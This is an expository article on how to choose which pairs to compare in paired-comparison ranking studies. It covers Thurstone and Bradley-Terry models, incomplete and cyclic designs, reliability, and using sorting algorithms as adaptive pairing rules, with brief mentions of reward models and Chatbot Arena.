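# Choosing which pairs to compare on a limited budget, from psychometric designs and tournaments to active preference querying

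## Why the choice of pairs matters when comparisons are scarce

Paired comparison is a method of ranking options by asking about them two at a time. The options may be essays, policy ideas, chess players, AI models or a single AI model's responses. A rater, usually a person but sometimes an AI model, picks the better of the two. After enough answers, a statistical model turns the wins and losses into a score for each option.

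A pool of n options (the pool is whatever can come up for comparison) contains n(n−1)/2 different pairs. Twenty options make 190 pairs, which one patient rater could work through. Three hundred make 44,850, and asking about each pair once would take about 374 hours at thirty seconds a judgement. One judgement per pair is rarely enough, since raters disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. So almost every project has a budget, the number of comparisons it can pay for or ask, that falls far short of the number of pairs. The pairing rule is the procedure that decides which two options a rater sees next, and the resulting scores depend on it more than a printed ranking usually shows.

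### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Asking for a mark out of ten would avoid the problem, since 300 options would need only 300 marks. But Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, point out that in education, standards vary between assessors, and a single assessor's standards can drift. Comparisons can also separate options that a coarse scale groups together. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, observes that a person who would put two things in the same like-or-dislike category may still prefer one when choosing between them.

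Comparisons are not always better than marks. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that as answers accumulate, the error shrinks at the same rate for both formats, apart from constant factors. The choice between them depends on how noisy a single answer is, so marks are fine when people give them consistently for the thing being judged.

The theory behind the method comes from Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. Psychologists of his day had students lift two weights and say which was heavier. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone recalled that he found it more interesting to ask which of two offences was more serious. He tabulated the share of students who chose each side of each pair, then asked whether a theory could restore entries that someone had erased. Every scheme that leaves pairs out relies on a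 theory that can fill in the missing entries.

His solution, the law of comparative judgement, dates from 1927. An option does not look equally good to a rater every time. Its apparent quality fluctuates around a typical value, and the rater picks whichever option seems better at that moment. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, defined the scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal curve. For two options with scale values S₁ and S₂, the law in full is

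S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of the two fluctuations and r is the correlation between them. The term x₁₂ is the observed share of wins converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the simplest version, which he called Case V, all the fluctuations are the same size and uncorrelated. With that common size as the unit, the law shrinks to S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 · x₁₂. Turned round, it gives a win probability:

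P(1 beats 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂)/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Thurstone warned against assuming equal fluctuations without an experimental test. Most later users have assumed them anyway.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its unit

The model in widest use today swaps the normal curve for a logistic one. Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s, and according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Each option i has one score uᵢ, and

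P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

Equivalently, the gap uᵢ − uⱼ is the natural logarithm of the odds that i beats j, so it is measured in logits. A gap of 0.69 logits means odds of two to one.

| Gap in logits | Chance that the stronger option wins | Odds | Information in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.250 |
| 0.69 | 67% | 2 to 1 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.197 |
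| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.045 |

(The last column gets its explanation below.)

The model greatly reduces the number of unknowns by deriving win probabilities from scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts n(n−1)/2 free parameters for n options if each pair has its own win probability, but only n−1 if the probabilities depend on scores. For 300 options, that is 44,850 against 299. However, no set of scores can describe a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

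In an early experiment, reported in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone gave 266 students all 171 pairs from a list of 19 offences, for about 45,000 judgements in total. The scale he fitted using his normal curve implied that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Most of the other predictions he checked were also close, though a few missed by 8 or 9 percentage points. However, the scale, which draws on each offence's record against the whole list, ranked rape as the most serious offence, while 56% of the students judged homicide more serious than rape when comparing the two directly.

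Thurstone acknowledged that this might be noise, and 56% of 266 people is only about two standard errors from an even split. Still, a researcher with a small budget who compared only that pair would probably have ranked homicide first, while one who spread the comparisons over the whole list might well have ranked rape first.

### Scores have no zero

Adding five logits to every score changes no win probability, because the formula contains only differences between scores. The zero point can't be determined from the data, so analysts set it by convention, making the scores sum to zero or setting one option's score to zero.

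A ranking built from paired comparisons shows only relative preference. Cattelan notes that two raters can give identical answers even if one likes everything on the list and the other dislikes all of it. The top-ranked policy idea may therefore be one that nobody wants. Researchers also cannot merge two separate studies of, say, soft drinks unless at least one drink appears in both, because they need a shared drink to fix the position of one scale relative to the other.

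The same problem can arise inside a single study. It is visible in the comparison graph, which has a point for each option and a line between any two that raters have compared. If the graph falls into two separate pieces, the data cannot determine the gap between an option in one piece and an option in the other, however many answers each piece has collected. Even in a connected graph, an option that has won every comparison it was in has an infinite best-fitting score, because raising its score always fits the data a little better. As Fang and colleagues explain, finite scores require that, however one divides the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

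### How much one answer tells

Some comparisons are hardly worth paying for. When a strong essay is compared with a very weak one, the result is predictable and barely changes the scores. The Bradley-Terry model quantifies how little such a comparison adds.

Write d for the gap between two options and p for the chance that the first one wins. Let y be 1 if it does win and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the answer is

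y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

On the logistic curve, p changes with d at the rate p(1−p). Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to d and cancelling terms leaves y − p, which is simply the surprise in the answer. Differentiating again gives −p(1−p). The size of this second derivative measures how sharply one answer pins down the gap, and statisticians call it the Fisher information, or just the information:

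information = p(1−p)

The information one comparison gives about the gap between two options peaks at 0.25 when they are evenly matched. At a gap of 0.69 logits it is still 0.222, so moderately uneven pairs are almost as informative. At 3 logits it falls to 0.045, and it takes about five and a half answers to learn as much about that gap as one answer reveals about the gap in an even pair. Thurstone recognized this in 1927. He wanted a 99% result to count for less than a 55% one when fitting the scale, and his weighting formula gives it roughly one-ninth the weight.

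However, the information depends on p, and p depends on the scores that the comparisons are supposed to find. Aiming for even pairs therefore requires estimating the scores along the way. This approach, called adaptive pairing, uses earlier answers to choose later pairs.

How precisely a study measures the gap between two options depends on indirect comparisons as well as on the information in each answer. If A has been compared with B, and B with C, the results also provide information about the gap between A and C. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) analyzes this by treating the comparison graph as an electrical network. Each comparison is a wire whose conductance is its information, p(1−p). The effective resistance between two options, which is what a meter would measure across those two points, approximates the variance of the estimated gap between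 them.

Suppose there are three evenly matched options and a budget of 200 comparisons. One schedule compares A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times. Each set of 100 has a conductance of 25 and so a resistance of 0.04, which gives a standard error of 0.20 logits for each of those two gaps. Between A and C the two resistances add up to 0.08, so the standard error is 0.28. Dividing the same 200 comparisons equally among all three pairs gives a standard error of 0.20 for every gap, which improves the estimate for A and C without making the other two worse.

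With 300 options, nobody can compare every pair, and choosing which pairs to compare gets harder. Theory has only recently begun to cover the uneven schedules that projects use. Most of the sharp guarantees about the error in each score assume that every pair had the same chance of selection, according to *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026).

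### The right pairs depend on the purpose

An examiner who has to grade every essay needs to place all of them on a scale. Errors matter as much at the bottom of the scale as at the top, so every essay needs a fair number of comparisons, and no group of essays should be linked to the rest by only a few comparisons.

A committee choosing three proposals to fund, by contrast, does not need to know whether a proposal ranks 200th or 250th, and further comparisons involving a proposal that is clearly out of contention are wasted. The hard part is telling the last proposal funded from the first one rejected. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) treats the simplest version, naming the single best option, as harder or easier depending on the gap between first and second place. Methods built to find the top options may not suit the examiner. Jayasinghe and colleagues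 found that earlier versions of one family of adaptive rules, which look one step ahead to estimate the value of each possible comparison, could pick out the top few options but did not recover the order of the rest.

A reward model is an AI model that learns from preference comparisons to score AI responses, including responses that were never compared. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's preferences. Reward models still use the Bradley-Terry formula, but a neural network computes each score from the text of the prompt and response, instead of each option having its own separately estimated score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the established theory for ranking a fixed list does not carry over directly, because one network has to score every response to every prompt.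 So in choosing pairs, it matters more which kinds of response are covered than which individual responses are. Ten more comparisons on a familiar kind of question may sharpen the scores there but do little for a kind missing from the data.

### Two kinds of harm

A pairing rule can distort the scale. The risk is most obvious with adaptive rules, which people use anyway because they can save so many comparisons. Maystre and Grossglauser (2017) recall in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* that, if raters never made mistakes, recovering a ranking from random pairs would take a number of comparisons that grows with n², while a good sorting algorithm would need only about n log n. But standard analyses assume that the choice of pairs is unrelated to how good the options are, and adaptive rules break that assumption by design. An essay that gets lucky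 in its first few comparisons will face different opponents afterwards than it otherwise would have. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning from the assessment researcher Tom Bramley that adaptive pairing in education biases the statistics and inflates reliability scores, which can make a distorted scale look unusually trustworthy. The usual reliability score is scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in the essays' scores that is not measurement error.

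The other harm is to whoever proposed an option that was rarely compared. An option's exposure is the number of comparisons it appears in, and in a well-connected graph where no pair repeats, exposure largely determines how precise its score can be. We can work out a typical case from the bounds that Han and colleagues give. If two options each have 100 comparisons against opponents of similar strength, the estimated gap between their scores has a standard error of roughly 0.28 logits. If one of them has only four comparisons, the standard error is at least 1 logit, and an error of that size would make two evenly matched options appear to have odds of nearly three to one.

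Options added late are especially exposed to this problem, as in wiki surveys, where participants can add ideas during voting. The problem may not be visible in the output. Many programs add a mild prior assumption that keeps all scores finite, so an idea that nobody has voted on still gets a score, usually near the middle of the table, where it looks just like an idea that hundreds of people have judged to be average.

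## Fixing the pairs in advance with an incomplete design

An incomplete design is a schedule that covers only some of the pairs and is drawn up before any answers arrive. Psychologists and food scientists relied on such schedules because nobody could refit the scores by hand after each answer. Even fitting them once was laborious. Bradley recalls in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that he and Terry published tables of ready-made solutions in the 1950s, but only for a few options and only for schedules that used every pair equally often. Harold Gulliksen, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, wanted to make large experiments short enough to run. His *A Least Squares Solution for Paired Comparisons with Incomplete Data* (1955) gave a quick procedure for scaling a table with missing entries.

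In Bradley's worked example, tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, but none of them compared version three with version four. Both were compared with versions one and two, so the fitted scores still provide an estimate for the missing pair, giving version three a 62% chance of beating version four.

### What a schedule needs before it can produce scores

*The Structure of Cyclic Paired-Comparison Designs* (David, 1963) restates two minimum requirements that the statistician Maurice Kendall set for an incomplete design in 1955. Every option should appear equally often, and the comparison graph should be connected, meaning that the options can't be split into two sets with no comparison between them. If they can, no number of answers will determine the gap between the two sets.

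Connecting n options takes at least n−1 pairs, so 300 essays need at least 299 of the 44,850 possible pairs. In *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, Kaiser and Serlin proved a theorem on how much data a least-squares solution needs, and it allows much of the data to be missing.

A connected schedule doesn't guarantee finite scores in the Bradley-Terry model, because the scores also depend on who wins. At the maximum-likelihood scores, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. An essay that won all ten of its comparisons would need ten win probabilities that add up to ten, but every probability on a logistic curve is below one, so the essay has no finite maximum-likelihood score. Similarly, the score of an essay that lost all ten diverges to minus infinity, because every probability is above zero.

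This can happen to a group of options even when none of them has a perfect record. Bradley alters the taste test so that versions two and three always beat versions one and four. Version two still sometimes loses to version three, and version one still sometimes beats version four, so the gap within each pair is finite, while the gap between the winning pair and the losing pair is infinite.

Bradley thought such cases unusual, but his taste tests had few options and dozens of answers about each. Suppose 300 equally good essays get four comparisons each. Each essay has a one-in-eight chance of winning all four or losing all four, so about 37 would have no finite score. With ten comparisons each, the expected number falls below one. Real essays differ in quality, which makes perfect records more common. Cattelan lists two remedies that give finite scores, a penalty on extreme scores and a bias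 correction. But the score of an essay that won every comparison then depends heavily on the penalty or correction the analyst chose.

### Eight options and 112 votes

A connected schedule can still be poor, but the electrical analogy from the previous section lets a designer compare schedules before collecting any data. Along a single route, variances add like resistors in series. If two separate routes connect a pair of options, the best estimate weights each route by the inverse of its variance, and the combined variance follows the rule for resistors in parallel.

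For networks too tangled for those rules, Han and colleagues use a matrix L. Its diagonal entries hold the total information from each option's comparisons, and its off-diagonal entries hold minus the information from each pair. With L† as the pseudo-inverse of L (L itself has no ordinary inverse, because the scores have no zero),

variance of the gap between i and j ≈ L†ᵢᵢ + L†ⱼⱼ − 2L†ᵢⱼ

This is the effective resistance between the two points. In Bradley's taste test, it gives a standard error of about 0.29 logits for the gap between versions three and four, roughly what 50 direct comparisons of the two would have given.

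With eight equally good options, each vote provides 0.25 units of information, so a budget of 112 votes provides 28 units. The designer chooses how to divide the votes among the pairs.

- **All pairs.** Each of the 28 pairs gets four votes and so a conductance of 1. Between any two options there is one direct wire and six two-step routes, each with a conductance of one half. The total is 4, so the resistance is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.5 logits.
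- **Star.** Raters compare one hub option with each of the other seven, 16 votes a time. Each wire has a resistance of 0.25. Two outer options are two wires apart, which gives 0.5 and a standard error of 0.71.
- **Ring.** Each option meets its two neighbours, with 14 votes per pair. Opposite options have two routes of four steps between them. Each route has a resistance of 1.14, and the two in parallel give 0.57, for a standard error of 0.76.
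- **Chain.** This is a ring with one link missing, so there are 16 votes per pair. The two ends are seven wires apart, with a resistance of 1.75 and a standard error of 1.32.

| Schedule | Pairs asked | Votes per pair | Standard error, pair asked directly | Standard error, worst-placed pair | Pairs left over for testing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 21 |
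| Two groups of four, cross-group pairs only | 16 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 9 |
| Star | 7 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Ring | 8 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Chain | 7 | 16 | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0 |

The fourth column shows that sixteen votes on a pair measure its gap no better than four votes do when the other 108 votes are spread over all the remaining pairs, because the indirect evidence from those votes exactly makes up the difference. Concentrating the votes therefore doesn't improve the estimates for the pairs that raters see, and it makes the estimates for the other pairs much worse.

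The last column matters too. Eight options have seven free scores, and a star or a chain has only seven pairs, so the model always fits the data perfectly and there is no way to test whether it is wrong. Bradley's taste test had five pairs and three free scores, which left two degrees of freedom for a test of fit, and the model passed.

Another weakness of the star is that it depends on a good choice of hub, because the hub appears in all 112 comparisons and every other option in only 16. If the hub turns out to be 2 logits better than everything else, most of the votes are predictable, and the standard error of the difference between two outer options rises from 0.71 to 1.09.

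### Balanced blocks

A balanced incomplete block design groups the options into small sets, called blocks, so that every pair of options appears together in the same number of blocks. Each rater compares every pair within one block. For seven options in blocks of three, the first block can be options 1, 2 and 4. Adding one to each number gives the next block (2, 3 and 5), and so on, with 1 following 7. The seven blocks produced this way contain each of the 21 pairs exactly once. A similar design covers 31 options with 31 blocks of six. Each rater reads six options and makes 15 comparisons, and together the raters cover all 465 pairs.

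Balanced blocks reduce the work per rater without changing the total number of pairs. They suit tastings and long essays, where each new option takes effort to taste or read, but they exist only for certain combinations of pool size and block size.

A designer has to give up full balance to cut the total. One method splits the options into equal groups and has raters compare only options from different groups. The second row of the table shows this design with two groups of four. It leaves out 12 of the 28 pairs, and the worst standard error rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. In David's tables, which cover five to 15 options, whenever a design of this kind exists, it matches the best available cyclic design.

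### Cyclic designs

Cyclic designs are more flexible. They place the options in a circle and pair those that are one or more chosen distances apart. Distance 1 pairs each option with the next one, distance 2 pairs it with the one after that, and so on. Each distance adds n pairs, or n/2 if it joins opposites, and every option appears equally often. The graph is connected if the pool size and the chosen distances have no common factor above 1. With six options, distance 2 alone gives two separate triangles.

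David computed an efficiency for each design, which compares its average variance with that of a schedule using all the pairs and the same total number of comparisons. For eight options, distance 1 alone (the ring) has an efficiency of 0.583. Distances 1 and 2 reach 0.887, and distances 1 and 3 reach 0.942. The last design is the two-groups-of-four schedule again, because odd distances join even-numbered options to odd-numbered ones.

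The best distances are hard to guess. With nine options, distances 1 and 3 give an efficiency of 0.905, compared with 0.847 for distances 1 and 2, although distance 3 alone would split the graph into three disconnected pieces. With ten options, a 20-pair design using distances 1 and 4 has an efficiency of 0.900, and adding the five pairs at distance 5 lowers it to 0.884.

If the number of partners per option stays fixed, efficiency falls as the pool grows. The best design with four partners per option drops from 0.942 for eight options to 0.842 for 15, while the ring drops from 0.583 to 0.350. *2-Cyclic Design in AHP* (2003) searched for the best pairs of distances for pools of up to 60 options. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is a decision method built on paired comparisons. With two distances, a pool of n options needs 2n pairs, so a pool of 60 needs 120 instead of 1,770.

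### Linked designs with a shared core

Options sometimes arrive in batches, such as this year's exam scripts and last year's. A linked design puts the same few core options into every batch to connect the separate scales.

The link itself has some error. Suppose each core script has 20 comparisons in each batch, against opponents of similar strength, so that its score has a standard error of about 0.45 logits on either scale. With one core script, the estimated offset between the scales has a standard error of about 0.63 logits, and using ten core scripts reduces this to about 0.20. This error moves one whole batch up or down relative to the other, so comparing more of the non-core scripts with each other does little to reduce it. The method also assumes that both sets of raters judge the core scripts the same way. If standards have changed between the two years, that change will look like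 a difference between the students.

Relying too heavily on a small core can also distort the scale. Han and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which two core options are each compared L times with every option outside the core, and no other pairs are compared. They set one core option 0.69 logits above the rest and the other 0.69 below. As the pool grows, the random error in the estimated gap between the two core options shrinks, but the estimate remains too large by about 3/(4L). With 300 other options and ten answers per pair, their large-sample formula gives a standard error of roughly 0.055 logits and a bias of roughly 0.075. An analyst who reported only the standard error would be overconfident about the gap between the two most-compared options.

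### Random pairs

A random schedule is the easiest to produce and needs no catalogue of designs. Its drawbacks are uneven exposure and, with a small budget, the risk of leaving an item out. If a computer draws about 850 of the 44,850 possible pairs among 300 essays, each essay has between five and six partners on average, but about one essay can be expected to have none. At an average of 20 comparisons per essay, the graph of comparisons is almost certain to be connected, but about three essays would still get ten comparisons or fewer and about four would get more than 30.

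Most projects therefore add constraints. A simple version shuffles the options into a random circle, asks about each pair of neighbours, then reshuffles and repeats. Each pass takes n comparisons for n options and includes every option in two of them. The graph is connected after the first pass. Ten passes over 300 essays take 3,000 comparisons. If all the essays were equally good, the standard error of the difference between two typical essays would be about 0.65 logits. Using the same 3,000 comparisons on a single ring, ten per pair, would raise the standard error to about 5.5 logits for essays on opposite sides of the ring, so their estimated order would be close to a guess.

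For large random schedules, Han and colleagues drop the usual assumption that every pair is equally likely to be selected. They show that the largest error in any gap shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, provided that the least likely pair has a chance somewhat above (log n)/n, the level at which a random graph becomes connected. Above that minimum, the chances can be as uneven as the designer likes. A project can therefore give extra comparisons to proposals near a funding cutoff without ruining the rest of the scale, as long as every other pair keeps a reasonable chance of selection. However, the theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it can't be used to calculate how many comparisons to buy.

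### How many comparisons are enough

For that, the best evidence comes from past studies. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected the raw answers from 101 sets of comparisons, about three-quarters of them in education. The median set had 40 options and 22 raters. They recalculated two measures of reliability for each. One was scale separation reliability:

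SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

Here SD² is the variance of the estimated scores and MSE is the average squared standard error. SSR therefore depends on how varied the pool is as well as on how precise the scores are. If the typical standard error is 0.6 logits, a varied pool whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 has an SSR of 0.91, while a more uniform pool with a standard deviation of 1 has an SSR of 0.64.

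The other measure, split-halves reliability, is more direct. The analyst divides the raters at random into two groups, fits a scale to each group's answers and correlates the two scales. The analyst repeats this many times and takes the median correlation. The result tends to understate reliability, because each scale uses only half the data. Across the 101 sets, the median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-halves reliability was 0.79.

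Kinnear and colleagues examined what drives reliability in the 64 sets they knew were non-adaptive, since adaptive pairing inflates SSR. They recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are options. Each comparison involves two options, so every option gets an exposure of 20. This tended to produce an SSR of at least 0.8 and a split-halves reliability of at least 0.7. For 300 essays, it means 3,000 comparisons, or 25 hours at thirty seconds each.

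Earlier advice varied. In *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues examined 49 assessments and recommended 10 to 14 comparisons per item for a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues suggest raising the usual threshold for an acceptable SSR from 0.7 to 0.8. When they split the real raters in half to simulate a second group, an SSR above 0.8 in one half was accompanied by a correlation above 0.7 between the halves in 32 of 35 cases.

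An exposure of 20 is a reasonable default, but it doesn't guarantee a high SSR. Exposure alone explained only 28% of the variation in SSR. In three studies where members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream and pizza, SSR stayed below 0.8 despite over 100 comparisons per sample, probably because people's tastes differ. One set with nine novice raters had an SSR of 0.76 but a split-halves reliability of only 0.26. There is also little evidence on very large pools, since only four of the 101 sets had more than 1,000 options.

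A reliable scale can still fail to separate two particular options. With a standard error of 0.65 logits, two essays have to differ by about 2 logits before a study has a 90% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out the cost of separating two options by direct comparison alone. If the better one wins with probability ½ + δ, the same 90% chance of detecting the difference takes about

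n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

direct votes, leaving out ties. Odds of two to one take about 95 votes, a 60% win rate takes 263, and a 55% win rate takes over 1,000.

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Of 34 model pairs with at least 200 votes, half had a margin so wide that about 26 votes would have been enough. But six pairs were within ten percentage points of an even split, and these typically needed about 500. A study that finds no difference between two close models may have been too small to detect one.

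Lee also considered dividing the votes differently among types of prompt. This can rescue such a study if the models differ mainly on a few types. But Lee proved that if the difference is spread over most types, no division does substantially better than giving each type its natural share. This result concerns the prompts used for a single pair of models, so it doesn't rule out savings from choosing better pairs.

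### When a fixed design is the better choice

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* points out that no schedule fixed in advance can be guaranteed to be the best, because the variances depend on scores that are not yet known. How much an adaptive rule could improve on a fixed schedule depends on how widely the options differ. When they are close together, almost any pair is informative, so there is little to gain. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 logits, a random pair yields about 0.12 units of information on average, against a maximum of 0.25, so even perfect matching could only about double the information from the same number of answers. Kinnear and colleagues give 1.5 to 3.5 logits as the typical range for the standard deviation of estimated scores, so the possible saving in comparisons is often worthwhile but not enormous.

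For an examiner who has to grade every script, that saving may not be worth the trouble. A fixed design guarantees each script its share of comparisons, and the usual standard errors and SSR apply because no answer influenced which pair came next. Raters can work at the same time, on paper if necessary, without waiting for anyone to refit the scores. The examiner can also publish the schedule beforehand, and so easily show that nobody steered a favoured script towards weak opponents.

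A fixed design is less efficient when only the top few options matter, because it can't drop weak options along the way. It also needs a complete list of options in advance, or at least a core set to which later options can be linked. When the pool is large and varied and answers are expensive, adaptive pairing can justify the software and extra checking it requires even if it only halves the number of answers needed.

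## Letting a sorting algorithm choose the pairs

The simplest adaptive pairing rules are sorting algorithms. They sort a list by comparing two items at a time and using each result to decide what to compare next. Whaley (1979), in *Collecting paired-comparison data with a sorting algorithm*, proposed having a person make the comparisons. The program shows the person two options and uses the answer as it would use the result of comparing two numbers.

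### Sorting eight options

Suppose eight essays are labelled A to H from best to worst, but the labels are hidden from both the rater and the program. Quicksort picks one essay at random, called the pivot, and has the rater compare it with all the others. The essays that beat the pivot go into one group and those that lose to it go into another. The program then repeats this within each group until no group has more than one essay.

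| Group to sort | Pivot | Pairs the rater compares | Pairs the program infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to H | D | D with A, B, C, E, F, G and H (7) | A, B and C each above E, F, G and H (12) |
| A, B, C | B | B with A and C (2) | A above C (1) |
| E, F, G, H | F | F with E, G and H (3) | E above G and H (2) |
| G, H | G | G with H (1) | none |

The rater makes 13 comparisons, and the program fills in the other 15 pairs by transitivity. If A beats D and D beats H, it records A as better than H without asking the rater.

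This run was a bit lucky, since eight options take about 17 comparisons on average. To find the average for any pool, consider two options k places apart and everything ranked between them, k + 1 options in all. They stay in the same group until one of them becomes a pivot. If that pivot is one of the original two, the rater compares the pair. If it lies between them, they go into different groups and never meet. So the chance of a comparison is 2/(k + 1), and adding this up over all pairs gives

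expected comparisons = 2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

For 100 options, that is about 650 comparisons out of 4,950 possible pairs. For 300, it is about 2,580 out of 44,850. Binary insertion does slightly better, needing at most 573 comparisons for 100 options. It places each new option by comparing it with the middle of the list sorted so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. No method can guarantee a full order of 100 options with fewer than 525 comparisons, because each answer can at best halve the number of orders still possible.

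The 2/(k + 1) formula also explains why sorting favours close pairs, even though the algorithm never estimates scores or calculates information. Quicksort always compares neighbours, because no option lies between them that could separate them. It compares the best and worst of 100 options in only 2% of sorts. About 60% of its comparisons are between options within ten places of each other, compared with 19% for random pairs.

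However, sorting compares some options more often than others. In a pool of 100, an option in the middle gets about 14 comparisons per sort on average, while the top and bottom options get about eight. A committee choosing the top few therefore gets the least data about the options it cares about most.

### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the rater makes one mistake and prefers H to D. H joins the group with A, B and C, loses to all of them and finishes fourth, while D, E, F and G each drop a place. The program also infers that H is better than E, F and G without showing the rater those pairs. *TSSort* (2016) points out that efficient sorts skip every unnecessary comparison, so they cannot detect a wrong answer.

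If every answer is wrong with the same small probability p, one run of Quicksort puts about p(n² + 3n − 2(n + 1)Hₙ) pairs in the wrong order, according to *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026). With 100 options and a 1% error rate, six or seven wrong answers lead to about 93 wrongly ordered pairs. Asking about all 4,950 pairs and keeping the answers as given would leave about 50 wrong, but it would take about eight times as many comparisons.

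Real raters' errors distort a sort less than purely random errors do, because real raters don't err at the same rate on every pair. Whaley first simulated sorts with purely random errors. With a quarter of the answers wrong, the rank correlation between the sorted order and the true one was only about 0.6. Then 12 adults judged which of two rectangles was larger, for 17 rectangles. Sorting took 83 comparisons per person, while the complete method, which compares every pair, took 136. A quarter of the answers were wrong, yet the average rank correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.82 for the complete method. Most of the mistakes were presumably between rectangles of nearly equal size, where they have little effect on the order. When Whaley combined the 12 people's results into one scale, the small advantage of the complete method disappeared.

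Quicksort can still be used when answers from different raters form cycles. Maystre and Grossglauser proved that it always finishes and never repeats a pair, whatever the answers, and that it almost always needs only on the order of n log n comparisons. The conclusion in *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011) that cycles rule out algorithms like Quicksort is therefore too strong. But Quicksort also returns an order when the preferences really are cyclic, so the order can't reveal that problem.

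### How far off Quicksort's order can be

Maystre and Grossglauser then worked out how much error to expect when answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. They assume the options are spread evenly along the scale, with random gaps that average 1/λ logits, so λ is roughly the number of options per logit. They measure error by displacement, the number of places each option is from its true rank, added up over all options. In the example with the slip, the displacement is eight: four for H and one each for D, E, F and G.

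The argument has two parts. A wrong answer about two options k places apart adds at most 2k to the displacement. (H and D are four places apart, so the slip did the maximum damage.) But the chance of such an error is at most (1 + 1/λ)^−k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. Multiplying the two and adding up over all pairs gives

expected displacement ≤ 2nλ(λ + 1)

For a fixed λ, the average error per option therefore doesn't grow with the size of the pool. They also show that, with high probability, no option is misplaced by more than a constant multiple of λ log n places. No method that asks about each pair at most once can achieve a total displacement that grows more slowly than n.

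The second result uses a fact that the computer scientist Nir Ailon had proved earlier. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Quicksort ranks one option above another with exactly the probability that it would win a direct comparison, even if the rater never sees the two together. Sorting 100 options once therefore takes about 650 questions and orders each of the 4,950 pairs as reliably as a single direct answer would. These orderings are not independent, though, because many of them depend on the same few pivots.

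The theorem assumes a fixed λ, which means that doubling the number of options also doubles the range of quality. In most pools it doesn't. Another 300 essays from the same schools will crowd into the range that the first 300 covered. For 300 evenly spread essays whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 logits, λ is about 43, and the bound allows an average error of nearly 4,000 places, far more than is possible in a pool of 300. The bound is pessimistic, since in simulations the error grew roughly in proportion to λ, not λ². But the theorem is little reason to trust a single sort of a crowded pool.

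### Sorting repeatedly and keeping only the answers

In practice, Maystre and Grossglauser recommend sorting the pool repeatedly, with new random pivots each time, until the budget runs out, even if that cuts the last sort short. They then discard the sorted orders and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the answers from all the sorts. Later answers can therefore outweigh a mistaken one that would have ruined an option's place in a single sort.

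Image-quality researchers had already used much of this method. In *Efficient method for paired comparison*, Silverstein and Farrell (2001) sorted images, recorded every comparison and used regression to turn the results into a scale. Each new image moved down a binary tree, taking one branch if it was judged better than the image at the fork and the other if it was judged worse. In *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012) used self-balancing trees because these keep the number of comparisons low and predictable.

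Maystre and Grossglauser added a systematic test against other pairing rules. These included random pairing, uncertainty sampling, which always picks the pair whose current scores are closest, and two Bayesian rules, which pick the pair whose answer is expected to give the most information about the scores. They also tried a second sorting algorithm, Mergesort, which merges short sorted lists into longer ones.

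In a simulation with 200 options, every adaptive rule clearly beat random pairing. The Bayesian rules did best, with uncertainty sampling almost level and the two sorting algorithms slightly behind. But the simulated scores covered about 40 logits, with a standard deviation of nearly 12, which is several times the usual spread in comparative judgement studies. When options are that far apart, most random pairs have a predictable winner and add little information, so the test probably overstates the advantage of all the adaptive rules.

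The second, more realistic dataset came from 5,000 people who had each ranked ten kinds of sushi from a list of 100. Whenever a pairing rule chose two kinds, the simulation used the preference of a randomly chosen person who had ranked both. From about 1,000 comparisons onwards, sorting was as accurate as the Bayesian rules. Uncertainty sampling got worse relative to the others as the budget grew, because it kept choosing from a small set of pairs whose order was almost impossible to determine.

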